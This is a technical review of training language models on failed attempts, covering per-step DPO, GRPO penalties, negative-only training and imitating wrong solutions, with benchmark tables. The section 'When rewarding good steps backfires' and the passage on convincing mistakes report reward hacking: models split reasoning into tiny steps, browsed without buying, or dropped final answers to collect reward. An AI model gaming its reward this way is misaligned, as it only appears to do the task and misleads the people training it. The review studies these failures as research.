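Per-step DPO also needs a lot of computation. Generating five completions per step for eight wrong solutions of eight steps each would take 320 completions per problem, compared with the 100 samples per problem that the researchers drew to collect right answers. The method makes most sense when good problems are scarce and computation is plentiful. The researchers spent about $3,000 in OpenAI credits on the synthetic data, while repeating all the experiments would take about 1,000 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

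Ordinary DPO, with whole right and wrong solutions paired at random, did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the synthetic solutions, and could do worse even after β was tuned. Pairing the solutions that differed most in wording, as *Smaug* does, helped somewhat but fell short of per-step DPO. Per-step DPO raised the average value of every step in the models' solutions, while ordinary DPO left the success rate low at early, critical steps. Per-step DPO also improved pass@5, so the gain was not confined to single answers.

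Part of the benefit of training on failed attempts comes from imitating their good steps, without penalising the bad ones. In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues collected right and wrong solutions, discarded the half containing the steps with the lowest advantages, and fine-tuned on the rest. This beat fine-tuning on all the right answers but did worse than per-step DPO, which also trains against the bad steps.

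### Bad steps in right answers

Solutions with correct final answers can also contain bad steps. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives $15 from her parents and twice that from her grandparents. The model correctly adds the gifts to get $45. It then writes that Betty needs 100 × 2 = $200 in total, does not use that figure, and correctly concludes that she is $5 short. This solution passes a final-answer check, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model to write the useless line about $200. On a new problem, the model might write a similar line and use the figure in it.

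This may explain a limit of training only on solutions with correct answers. When the researchers kept the problems fixed and added more of the model's own solutions with correct answers, accuracy stopped improving, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. To test this, they found steps after which the model usually failed and inserted them at random into solutions with correct answers. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated them. Per-step DPO on the weaker model's own attempts then raised its accuracy by more than 6 points.

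The damage in this test was artificial, so the 6 points don't measure how much harm such steps do in ordinary data. In a related experiment with natural solutions, the researchers also looked for low-value steps in the model's right answers and added them to the DPO data as rejected examples. On MATH, this lowered the error rate at every dataset size.

### When the model makes too few mistakes

A model's failures are useful only if it still fails for informative reasons. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a puzzle small enough to analyse. The model is given a list of links between numbered points, which form two paths out from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to a given end. In one puzzle, the centre is point 8, which links to 3 and 17, and the path to 13 is 8, 17, 14, 13. Only the choice between 3 and 17 is hard, because the model has to trace the path backwards from 13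 to make it. After that, the model can copy each next point from the list.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 30,000 such puzzles. It learned the copying quickly but memorised the hard choice for each training puzzle, which doesn't help with new puzzles. They then applied per-step DPO to versions of the model trained for 60, 200 and 580 updates. Test errors dropped sharply for the first two, but for the third, per-step DPO did no better than continued fine-tuning.

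By 580 updates, the model had memorised the training puzzles so well that nearly every completion succeeded. The hard choice then had about the same value as the easy steps, so the training had nothing to correct. The memorised choice looked like a good step because it led to correct answers on the puzzles used to measure it. For the mathematics experiments, the researchers collected correct answers from a version of the model fine-tuned for only two epochs.

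### Step values in long reasoning

Most later work uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts instead of DPO on stored pairs. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage if the reward depends only on the final answer. But *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that GRPO still assigns some credit to steps when several attempts begin with the same text.

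In the milk example, subtracting the average reward of 3/8 gives each right attempt an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. An opening shared by the three right attempts and two of the wrong ones has an average advantage of +0.225, so training reinforces it. An opening shared by all eight attempts averages zero. This correction works only where the openings match token for token, and it disappears if every attempt fails.

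Sampling completions from partial answers gives more precise credit to individual steps. The older proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm trains a separate network to predict the expected reward from each point in an answer. *VinePPO* (2024) found that this network often failed to distinguish promising steps from unproductive ones. Replacing the network's predictions with estimates from sampled completions consistently outperformed PPO on mathematics.

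The number of tokens needed to estimate the value of each step rises quickly with the length of the attempt. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the number of extra completions is the number per position times the number of positions. For an attempt of 7,000 tokens in 100 steps, eight completions from each step make 800 completions. They average about half the length of the attempt, so generating them takes about 400 times as many tokens as the attempt itself. Sampling is already the most time-consuming part of training. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured it at 49% of the time per update, and 58% with long reasoning.

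Accuracy also suffers when many steps remain. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves that in a simple chain of steps, the number of completions needed to estimate a step's value grows exponentially with the number of steps left. If each remaining step succeeds 90% of the time, a completion succeeds 35% of the time with ten steps left but 0.5% of the time with fifty left. With fifty steps left, all eight completions would fail 96% of the time, making a good step look like a pit.

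*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) reduces the computation by estimating the value of equal-length blocks instead of steps and by branching its samples in a tree. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) samples no completions beyond one attempt per problem, and weights each token by how much the model's predictions change in hindsight. With 8-billion-parameter models, it trained 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as GRPO with eight attempts per problem. It was more accurate than GRPO on mathematics but less accurate on code and on household tasks in a text game.

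### Finding the first mistake by reading

An option that needs fewer resources is to have a model read the failed attempt and point out the error. *CAPO* (2025) has a language model list the wrong steps in one pass and gives their tokens an extra penalty. *Cliff* (2026) has a teacher model mark only the first mistake, then penalises the text from there on and gives the text before it a higher advantage.

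Liu and colleagues use a process reward model for this, the 7-billion-parameter verifier that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on filtered step labels. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the error, and part of the text before it earns half the reward of a right answer. These are average single-answer scores on eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with the average step score added to the reward | GRPO with a reward for the good opening |
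|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The last two columns both use step scores from a process reward model. Averaging the scores into one reward for the whole answer produced a worse generator than plain GRPO did. Using them only to locate the error added 1.4 to 1.9 points and increased running time by about 10%. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, pass@128 rose by 2.5 to 6.6 points, or two to four problems.

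*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) supports the same point in a different task, writing tests that reveal bugs. Giving each step its own advantage raised the share of fully successful tests from 25.2% with GRPO to 27.7%. It also did better than combining the step scores into one number for the whole attempt.

It is less clear that a good opening is worth much by itself. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, Liu and colleagues' model failed 32 times from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. That comparison is uneven, because the model got 32 tries from every such opening, or up to 1,024 per problem. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, gave each option 32 tries on 334 problems that their 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times:

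| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Correct opening of a failed attempt | 31 | 0.07% |
| Correct opening plus the mistaken step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Correct opening plus a corrected step | 80 | 1.56% |

On these hard problems, the correct opening didn't help. The model needed a better next step, and lowering the probability of the mistake would not have provided one.

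The same model compared its failed attempt with a reference solution, found the first error and wrote a single replacement step, usually under 200 tokens. Without the reference solution, its corrections led to only 47 solved problems. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct openings followed by the replacement steps, and continued training it with GRPO. The approach suits long reasoning because it doesn't require generating completions from every step, and more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

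On 40 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the model's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning, which reached 23.5% without the corrected steps. Yang and colleagues report an average of 33.7 for their method and 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone, but these averages include scores on the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0, a gain of about 3 points.

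Once the first error is found, a training method still needs a rule for penalising what follows it. *ACPO* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same AIME problems and found that the model became much less certain after its first mistake. A penalty aimed at uncertain tokens would therefore fall mostly on those after the mistake, so *ACPO* concentrates the penalty on tokens the model wrote with confidence.

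### When rewarding good steps backfires

A model can learn to collect rewards for a good start without finishing the task. When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first error, their model split its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the error and so increased its reward. They fixed this by withholding the reward from the last part of the text before the error.

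Failures were much worse in tasks where a model acts over many turns. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes early trials that rewarded every turn before the first error. In a simulated online shop, the score was 42 points lower than that of a method without this reward, because the model could earn credit for browsing correctly without buying anything. In a question-answering task with a search engine, the success rate fell to zero, and 96% of attempts ended without an answer.

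True advantages would not reward browsing without buying, because they add up to the final result minus the starting value, and that total can't be positive if the agent never buys anything. Bonuses for correct steps can add up to a positive total even when the attempt fails. They can still be useful early in training, because they let the model learn from a task even when all its attempts fail. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), an agent had to find and move objects in a simulated house. Even when all eight attempts at a task failed, a separate model gave high scores to steps such as opening the fridge and low scores to steps that did nothing.

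One compromise is to reduce the weight of the step reward as training goes on. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tried this on video editing, where training on final results alone raised a model's overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a step reward with a constant weight gave lower scores than training on final results alone on three of the four types of task. When the weight shrank over time, the overall score reached 0.447.

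## Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning, including GRPO, gives the whole attempt a single score instead of looking for the faulty step. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, note that many open projects adopted GRPO as their default, often without giving a reason.

### What GRPO does with eight attempts

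The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the usual formula for the advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts at the same problem, where r is the reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the milk example, three attempts earn a reward of 1 and five earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. The advantages total +3.87 for the right attempts and −3.87 for the wrong ones.

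For each token, training then multiplies the attempt's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and tries to maximise the result. This makes tokens in right attempts more probable and tokens in wrong attempts less probable. A limit called clipping, commonly set to 0.2, stops GRPO from rewarding a change once a token's probability has risen by 20% in a right attempt or fallen by 20% in a wrong one.

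Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write the advantages in terms of p, the share of attempts that are right. A right attempt gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). For groups of eight, this gives:

| Right attempts | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
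| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A wrong answer to a problem the model nearly always solves thus gets seven times the penalty of a wrong answer to one it rarely solves. If all eight attempts fail, the advantages are all zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) GRPO can therefore learn from the five wrong answers to the milk problem only because the model also solved it three times.

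*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +0.625 and −0.375. Thrampoulidis and colleagues' formulas show that this mainly changes how much weight each problem gets. With the division, a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts gets 66% of the weight of one that it solves half the time. Without the division, it gets 44%.

### Training on only the right or only the wrong answers

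Zhu and colleagues, whose loss has one sum for right solutions and another for wrong ones, trained models on each sum alone. They used the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight new attempts at each problem in a batch. Positive-only training ignored the wrong attempts, and negative-only training ignored the right ones. They also tried a weighted variant that uses both but multiplies the reward for right answers by 0.1. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, in percent:

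| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted variant | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, negative-only training, which never rewards a right answer, came within a point of PPO on pass@1 and kept all of the base model's coverage. Positive-only training lost 5.7 points of coverage, or about 285 of the 5,000 test problems. The AIME figures are much weaker evidence, because one problem is worth 3.3 points and the best and worst coverage scores are only four problems apart. Positive-only training had the highest pass@1 on both AIME and AMC23, another small competition set.

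The probabilities of right and wrong solutions add up to one, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. If training could average over every solution the model might write, both halves of the loss would therefore push the model in exactly the same direction. The different results must come from practical details, mainly that training uses only eight attempts at a time.

Positive-only training makes the right solutions that happened to be sampled more likely and all other solutions less likely, including right ones that were not sampled. It does this even when all eight attempts are right, and these chance preferences build up. Negative-only training makes no update when all eight are right, which Zhu and colleagues count among its main advantages. They tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly with positive-only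 training, fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO, and stayed close to the base model's level with negative-only training.

Zhu and colleagues' other model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, where it scores 94.5% on MATH. They trained it with this mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while positive-only training gave no improvement. This shows that penalties can bring out a skill the model already has, but it is little evidence about whether they can teach a new one.

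### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by how a penalty changes the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If a wrong attempt contains token y, and π_v is the probability of token v at that point, the change in v's logit is proportional to

$$\Delta z_v \;\propto\; \begin{cases} -\,\pi_y\,(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y\\[2pt] +\,\pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{if } v \neq y\end{cases}$$

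Suppose the model must state how many gallons Mrs. Lim sold, and each number is one token. It gives probability 0.6 to 200, which ignores the unsold milk, 0.3 to the correct 176, and 0.1 to 126, which leaves out this morning's milk. It writes 200, and the attempt fails. The logits change by −0.24 for 200, +0.18 for 176 and +0.06 for 126. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. Most of the probability that 200 lost has gone to 176, because the model already preferred it to 126.

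If 126 instead starts at 0.3 and the correct 176 at 0.1, the same penalty raises 126 to 0.38 and 176 only to 0.11. If the model then writes 126 and training penalises that, the probabilities become 0.59 for 200, 0.29 for 126 and 0.11 for 176, so the two penalties almost cancel out.

A single success would help far more here. PPO and GRPO use the ratio of new to old probability, which removes the factor π_y from the formula. A successful attempt that wrote 176 would then raise the logit of 176 by 0.9 and lower the others by 0.6 and 0.3, taking the probability of 176 from 0.10 to 0.31 in one step. Penalties alone therefore work best for models whose second choice is usually right. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted variant for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. They found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates with negative-only training but not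 with the weighted variant, which suggests that long training needs some reward for right answers.

### Tests on other models and with weaker checks

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the comparison on a mathematics model, a general base model and a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It also found that rewarding right answers sharpens what a model already does, that penalising wrong answers encourages exploration, and that training needs both. All three models are Qwen models or derived from them. The conference version of Zhu and colleagues' paper adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reports the same overall finding, that negative-only training improves on the base model at every k.

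The case for training only on failures is stronger when answers marked right may be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* trained Qwen3 models on code using only the public tests that come with each problem. Depending on the benchmark, 20% to 67% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and GRPO would reward all of them.

The method it proposes, NOPO, penalises failed attempts and doesn't reward passing ones. The penalty weakens as an attempt becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. It is also multiplied by the share of the group that passed. If three of eight attempts pass, the multiplier is 0.375, which is also the weight of a wrong attempt in *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s version of GRPO. NOPO is therefore close to that version, except that it doesn't reward right answers and its penalty fades.

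These are average pass@16 scores over three code benchmarks, one of logic puzzles and one of mathematics, in percent:

| Model | No training | GRPO | Weighted variant | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 52.1 |

The results support Zhu and colleagues' claim that extra weight on failures helps when a system draws many samples, though for the larger model the weighted variant led GRPO by only half a point. Pass@16 doesn't show whether single answers improved. On the mathematics problems, where a language model checked the solutions for errors, GRPO scored 77.0% and NOPO 76.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model.

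### Penalties that reach right answers

The logit formula implies that penalising a wrong attempt has little effect on tokens with probability near 1. If a token has probability 0.99, its logit falls by only 0.0099, so ordinary grammar hardly changes. But if a correct reasoning step in the same attempt has probability 0.6, its logit falls by 0.24, exactly as much as that of a mistake with the same probability.

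Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalising wrong answers affects right ones. They tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they took a fresh copy of the model, had it make eight attempts, applied a single GRPO update and checked how the log-probability of the right attempts had changed. Many right attempts gained very little, and some became less probable. When they repeated the update without the penalties, many of these attempts gained several times as much.

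This is the likelihood displacement already seen with DPO, although here the model had just generated the attempts itself. Right answers gained the least likelihood when the wrong attempts at the same question were nearly correct, or had the correct answer in the wrong format. For example, one wrong attempt at counting the odd primes below 30 lists the primes correctly and sets out to find which are also odd, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the whole attempt, although most of its text also belongs in a right answer.

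Their remedy, NTHR, compares the model's hidden states along the wrong attempt with those along the right ones, and reduces the penalty where the two are very similar. In the example, the tokens it picks out include "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO, but the largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, depends heavily on one small test. That model's AMC score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, or five problems out of 40, while its scores on MATH500 and Olympiad problems fell. *ResRL* (2026) similarly separates out what a wrong answer's internal representation shares with those of right answers, and suppresses only the rest.

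Penalising wrong answers can be worthwhile even if it slows the growth of right answers. Deng and colleagues found that, on some questions, right answers gained more when the update included the penalties. In full training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO, which includes the penalties, averaged 41.1%, and positive-only training averaged 39.8%. The benefit of the penalties is uncertain, because a single AIME problem accounts for half of that gap.

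### How much of GRPO's gain comes from wrong answers

Xiong and colleagues tested the common belief that GRPO does well because it uses wrong answers. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem, and tuned each method separately. Their positive-only method, RAFT++, is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh attempts, with the same probability ratios and clipping as GRPO. These are average single-answer scores on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

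| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Right answers only (RAFT++) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reward of +1 or −1 for every answer (Reinforce) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce, omitting problems with all answers right or all wrong | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Penalising every wrong answer gave worse results than ignoring them all. Reinforce matched GRPO when it left out problems on which every attempt got the same mark. In further tests with the Llama model, removing problems on which every attempt was wrong had the largest effect. Removing those on which every attempt was right did little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats Reinforce mainly because it ignores problems on which every attempt was wrong.

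One of their own results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's mean reward also sets every advantage in an all-wrong group to zero, so it should have helped about as much as removing those groups. In their test, it did not improve results and made training less stable. All-wrong groups do seem to harm plain Reinforce, but it is less clear that ignoring them fully explains GRPO's success.

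Zhu and colleagues also penalised groups in which every answer was wrong, apparently without harm, perhaps because the problems were easier for their model. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts on about 12% of MATH test problems. Xiong and colleagues' Llama model averaged 13.1% on its tests. At that success rate, at least 57% of groups of four would contain no right answer, so most of the training would consist of penalties with no success to balance them.

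In all three comparisons, training on wrong answers improved pass@1 little, if at all. GRPO beat positive-only training by 0.2 and 0.8 points in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and by 1.3 points in Deng and colleagues'. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it was 2.2 points ahead on MATH but about a point behind on AIME 2025 and AMC23. Wrong answers have a larger and more consistent effect on the variety of outputs. Xiong and colleagues' positive-only method learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 or so rounds, then slowed as its entropy collapsed, and GRPO overtook it.

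Training can also preserve variety without using wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow faster. With this change, the Llama model's entropy stayed higher and positive-only training performed better in its later stages.

### Problems that the model never solves

Ignoring all-wrong groups avoids the harm but leaves the hardest problems out of training. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no right answer 92% of the time.

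The usual response is to accept the loss. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, masks groups in which every attempt has the same mark. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) justifies this theoretically and reports that it makes training more stable. NOPO gives all-wrong groups a weight of zero because, when no attempt has passed, there is no sign that the model has anything better to move towards. Penalties may then only replace old failures with new ones, as in the example where both 200 and 126 were wrong.

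Drawing more attempts is a more direct remedy. With 512 attempts, as in *BroRL*, the chance of finding no right answer to the same 1-in-100 problem falls to 0.6%. This takes 64 times as many attempts as a group of eight, and it doesn't help if the model's chance of success is zero. The model then needs outside help, such as the teacher's solutions and corrected steps described earlier.

A developer can also give more weight to the few successes on hard problems. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that training directly for pass@K multiplies the usual update for each problem by K(1−p)^(K−1), where p is now the model's true chance of success. With K = 8, the factor is 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time and 0.3 for one it solves 37.5% of the time. Groups with no right answer still contribute nothing. For groups whose marks are all the same, *Mechanistically Interpreting the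 Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) cites a method by Le and colleagues that uses the entropy of the model's predictions to set advantages.

### Wrong answers from an older version of the model

Penalties are safest when the model has just written the mistakes. As a mistake becomes rare, the model stops producing it, so the penalties stop too. But training can keep penalising a stored mistake however improbable it becomes, and its log-probability can fall without limit. Lowering it further doesn't correct anything the model still does, and may shift probability between other answers in harmful ways. Rewarding a stored right answer is less risky because its probability can't rise above one.

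Even RLVR uses slightly out-of-date attempts. The developers of *DeepSeek-V3.2* generate a large batch of attempts and split it into several updates, so the model has already changed by the time it reaches the later ones. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Their method skips a wrong attempt of T tokens if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} \;>\; \delta$$

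Here π_old is the probability a token had when the model wrote it, π is its current probability, and δ is a threshold the developers choose. Small differences per token add up, so an average log(π_old/π) of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens means the whole attempt is now about 22,000 times less probable.

The rule applies only to attempts with negative advantages, and correct attempts stay in the training data however much the model has changed. The developers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it no longer makes can mislead it. They found that skipping these outdated mistakes stabilised some training runs that were otherwise unstable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* is a large model whose reinforcement learning ran for thousands of steps, so the problem also occurs at large scale. However, a more stable run doesn't by itself show that the model reasons better.

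Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same imbalance with a simpler rule. They set the advantage to r − V, the reward minus an adjustable baseline. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, V = 0 trains only on right answers, V = 1 trains only on wrong ones, and values in between use both. Their analysis found that a model can safely train on both kinds when the attempts are its own current ones, but that attempts from an older or different model work better with more weight on the right answers. Experiments with a simple choice task and with language models supported this.

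Moderately old failures still seem usable, provided that training limits how strongly it penalises them. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* derives conditions under which GRPO improves a model using attempts from an earlier version, and in its experiments, training on these attempts matched or beat training on current ones. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs likewise did as well with new solutions every 100 updates as with new solutions at every update.

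### More convincing mistakes

Wrong answers also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Di and colleagues argue that most failures are too easy to tell from right answers, so they trained a separate model to write convincing wrong answers. They reversed the usual reward, so that a well-formatted wrong answer earns 1 point, plus bonuses if a reward model and a language-model judge rate its reasoning highly. A right answer earns only the judge's bonus, and a badly formatted answer loses a point. Without the format rule, the model could earn the point for a wrong answer by leaving out the final answer.

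The mistakes that this model writes tend to be false facts or misapplied theorems inside otherwise coherent reasoning, whereas ordinary failures more often contain logical errors. Di and colleagues took models that had already been through GRPO and trained them further with DPO. The preferred answers were the model's own right ones, and the rejected answers were either ordinary failures or the convincing kind. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two of science questions, recalculated from the individual scores, in percent:

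| Model | No training | GRPO | GRPO, then DPO with ordinary failures | GRPO, then DPO with convincing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.1 | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.5 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but their scores show gains of only 0.3 to 0.6 points over GRPO alone. The 2.03 figure matches the gap between their method and a different baseline, the GRPO model fine-tuned on wrong reasoning. More strikingly, training on ordinary failures made all three models worse, lowering the smallest Qwen model's score by over 4 points.

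Deng and colleagues found the most displacement where wrong answers resembled right ones, so training on convincing mistakes has its own risk. Di and colleagues also took their rejected answers from a different model, which should have made them less useful by Arnal and colleagues' reasoning. Training on these answers still gave a small benefit despite both problems.

Marking answers accurately mattered much more. In a separate test on the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO with convincing failures raised the average on the five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3% to 34.5%. When the researchers removed the rule that rejected answers had to be wrong, some right answers were penalised too, and the average fell to 27.0%.

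## Imitating wrong answers, marking them, or showing them as context

DPO and reinforcement learning both use a wrong answer by making it less probable, at least relative to a right one. A developer can also train on a wrong answer without lowering its probability. For example, the developer can fine-tune a model on attempt 2 at the milk problem, which leaves out the 24 unsold gallons, either as if it were right or with a label that marks it as wrong. A stronger model, the teacher, can repair the mistake, and the developer can then train the model on the repaired solution. Or the developer can put the failed attempt in the prompt and train the model on what it writes next.

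### Imitating solutions that end in a wrong answer

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that training a model to imitate wrong answers sometimes worked much better than training it to imitate right ones. They had Qwen3-8B write long solutions to mathematics problems and to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They discarded solutions longer than 8,192 tokens and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones, about 3,600 of each for mathematics and 8,700 of each for MMLU. They then fine-tuned smaller and larger "student" models for 20 passes on the right solutions, the wrong solutions, or both.

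These are the results for students trained on mathematics, in percent. "General" is the average of MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks:

| Student | Math, untrained | Math, right-only | Math, wrong-only | General, untrained | General, right-only | General, wrong-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
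| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.3 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.7 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

On mathematics, it made little difference whether the students imitated right or wrong solutions. The biggest gaps come from AMC, a test of 40 problems. Without it, the students trained only on right solutions lead by 0 to 1.8 points. On general reasoning, the students trained only on wrong solutions lead by 10 to 15 points, which is far too much to be chance on tests of this size.

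The effect was much weaker in the other direction. Among Qwen students trained on MMLU solutions, the wrong-only ones did 2 to 5 points worse on general reasoning. On mathematics, again without AMC, they were ahead by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, though the Llama student gained 4.9. An explanation has to account for why wrong mathematics solutions helped with general questions much more than wrong answers to general questions helped with mathematics.

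Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of wrong solutions. They think right solutions resemble one another, so a student quickly learns a narrow template, while wrong solutions contain many different errors and are harder to memorise. The training loss did fall more slowly on wrong solutions. Students trained on them also had higher entropy while reasoning and used words like "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often.

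To exploit this, they designed a weighting scheme, GLOW, for training on right and wrong solutions together. It gives each example the weight

$$w_i = \alpha\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_i)\big)$$

where Δ_i is how far the example's loss fell since the previous pass, and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss fell by 0.01 gets a weight of 0.47, and one whose loss fell by 0.2 gets 0.08. The scheme mostly favoured wrong solutions early in training. For the 7-billion-parameter student trained on mathematics, it raised the general score from 65.6% with ordinary training on the mixture to 67.3%, and the mathematics score from 52.7% to 55.2%.

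Scores measured during training fit the overfitting part of this account poorly. If right-only students were memorising a template, their general scores should fall as training continues. But the 32-billion-parameter right-only student's scores rose between the 5th and 20th passes, from 76.5% to 79.0% on MMLU and from 46.8% to 54.3% on MMLU-Pro. Its scores started well below the wrong-only student's and stayed below them.

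*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached a lower training loss than those trained on another model's solutions, but did worse on new problems. This agrees with Tian and colleagues that a fast-falling loss can be a bad sign. However, removing the solutions that most often branched into new lines of thought improved results by an average of 3.6% on five benchmarks, so more exploratory text is not always better.

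### How many of the wrong answers were wrong

Most of the mathematics solutions marked wrong may have been correct. Tian and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each one to an error category, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 (71%) in "Evaluation System". Their prompt defines this category as covering solutions marked wrong because the answer key was incorrect or because the checking software misread a correct answer. For MMLU the share was 23%, and the largest category was logical errors.

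One language model assigned the labels and had to choose a single category for each solution, so the true share could be quite different. But even a much lower share would change what the experiment compares. The right-only students imitated solutions whose answers the software could match to the key, while many of the wrong-only students' examples may have been good solutions that it could not match. The two sets were equal in size but could still differ in the kinds of problem they contained and the form of their answers. The figures also weaken the argument from variety, since only 1,061 mathematics solutions were left for the other eight error categories.

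The solutions that really were wrong could still be useful to imitate. Tian and colleagues give an example about a graph of the distance Sam drove between 6 and 11 in the morning. The axis labels rise by 40 miles for every two grid lines, but the solution counts 40 miles for each line. This gives 320 miles instead of 160, which the solution correctly divides by five hours to get 64 miles per hour instead of 32. Only the reading of the axis is wrong, so a student model that imitates the solution trains mostly on correct reasoning.

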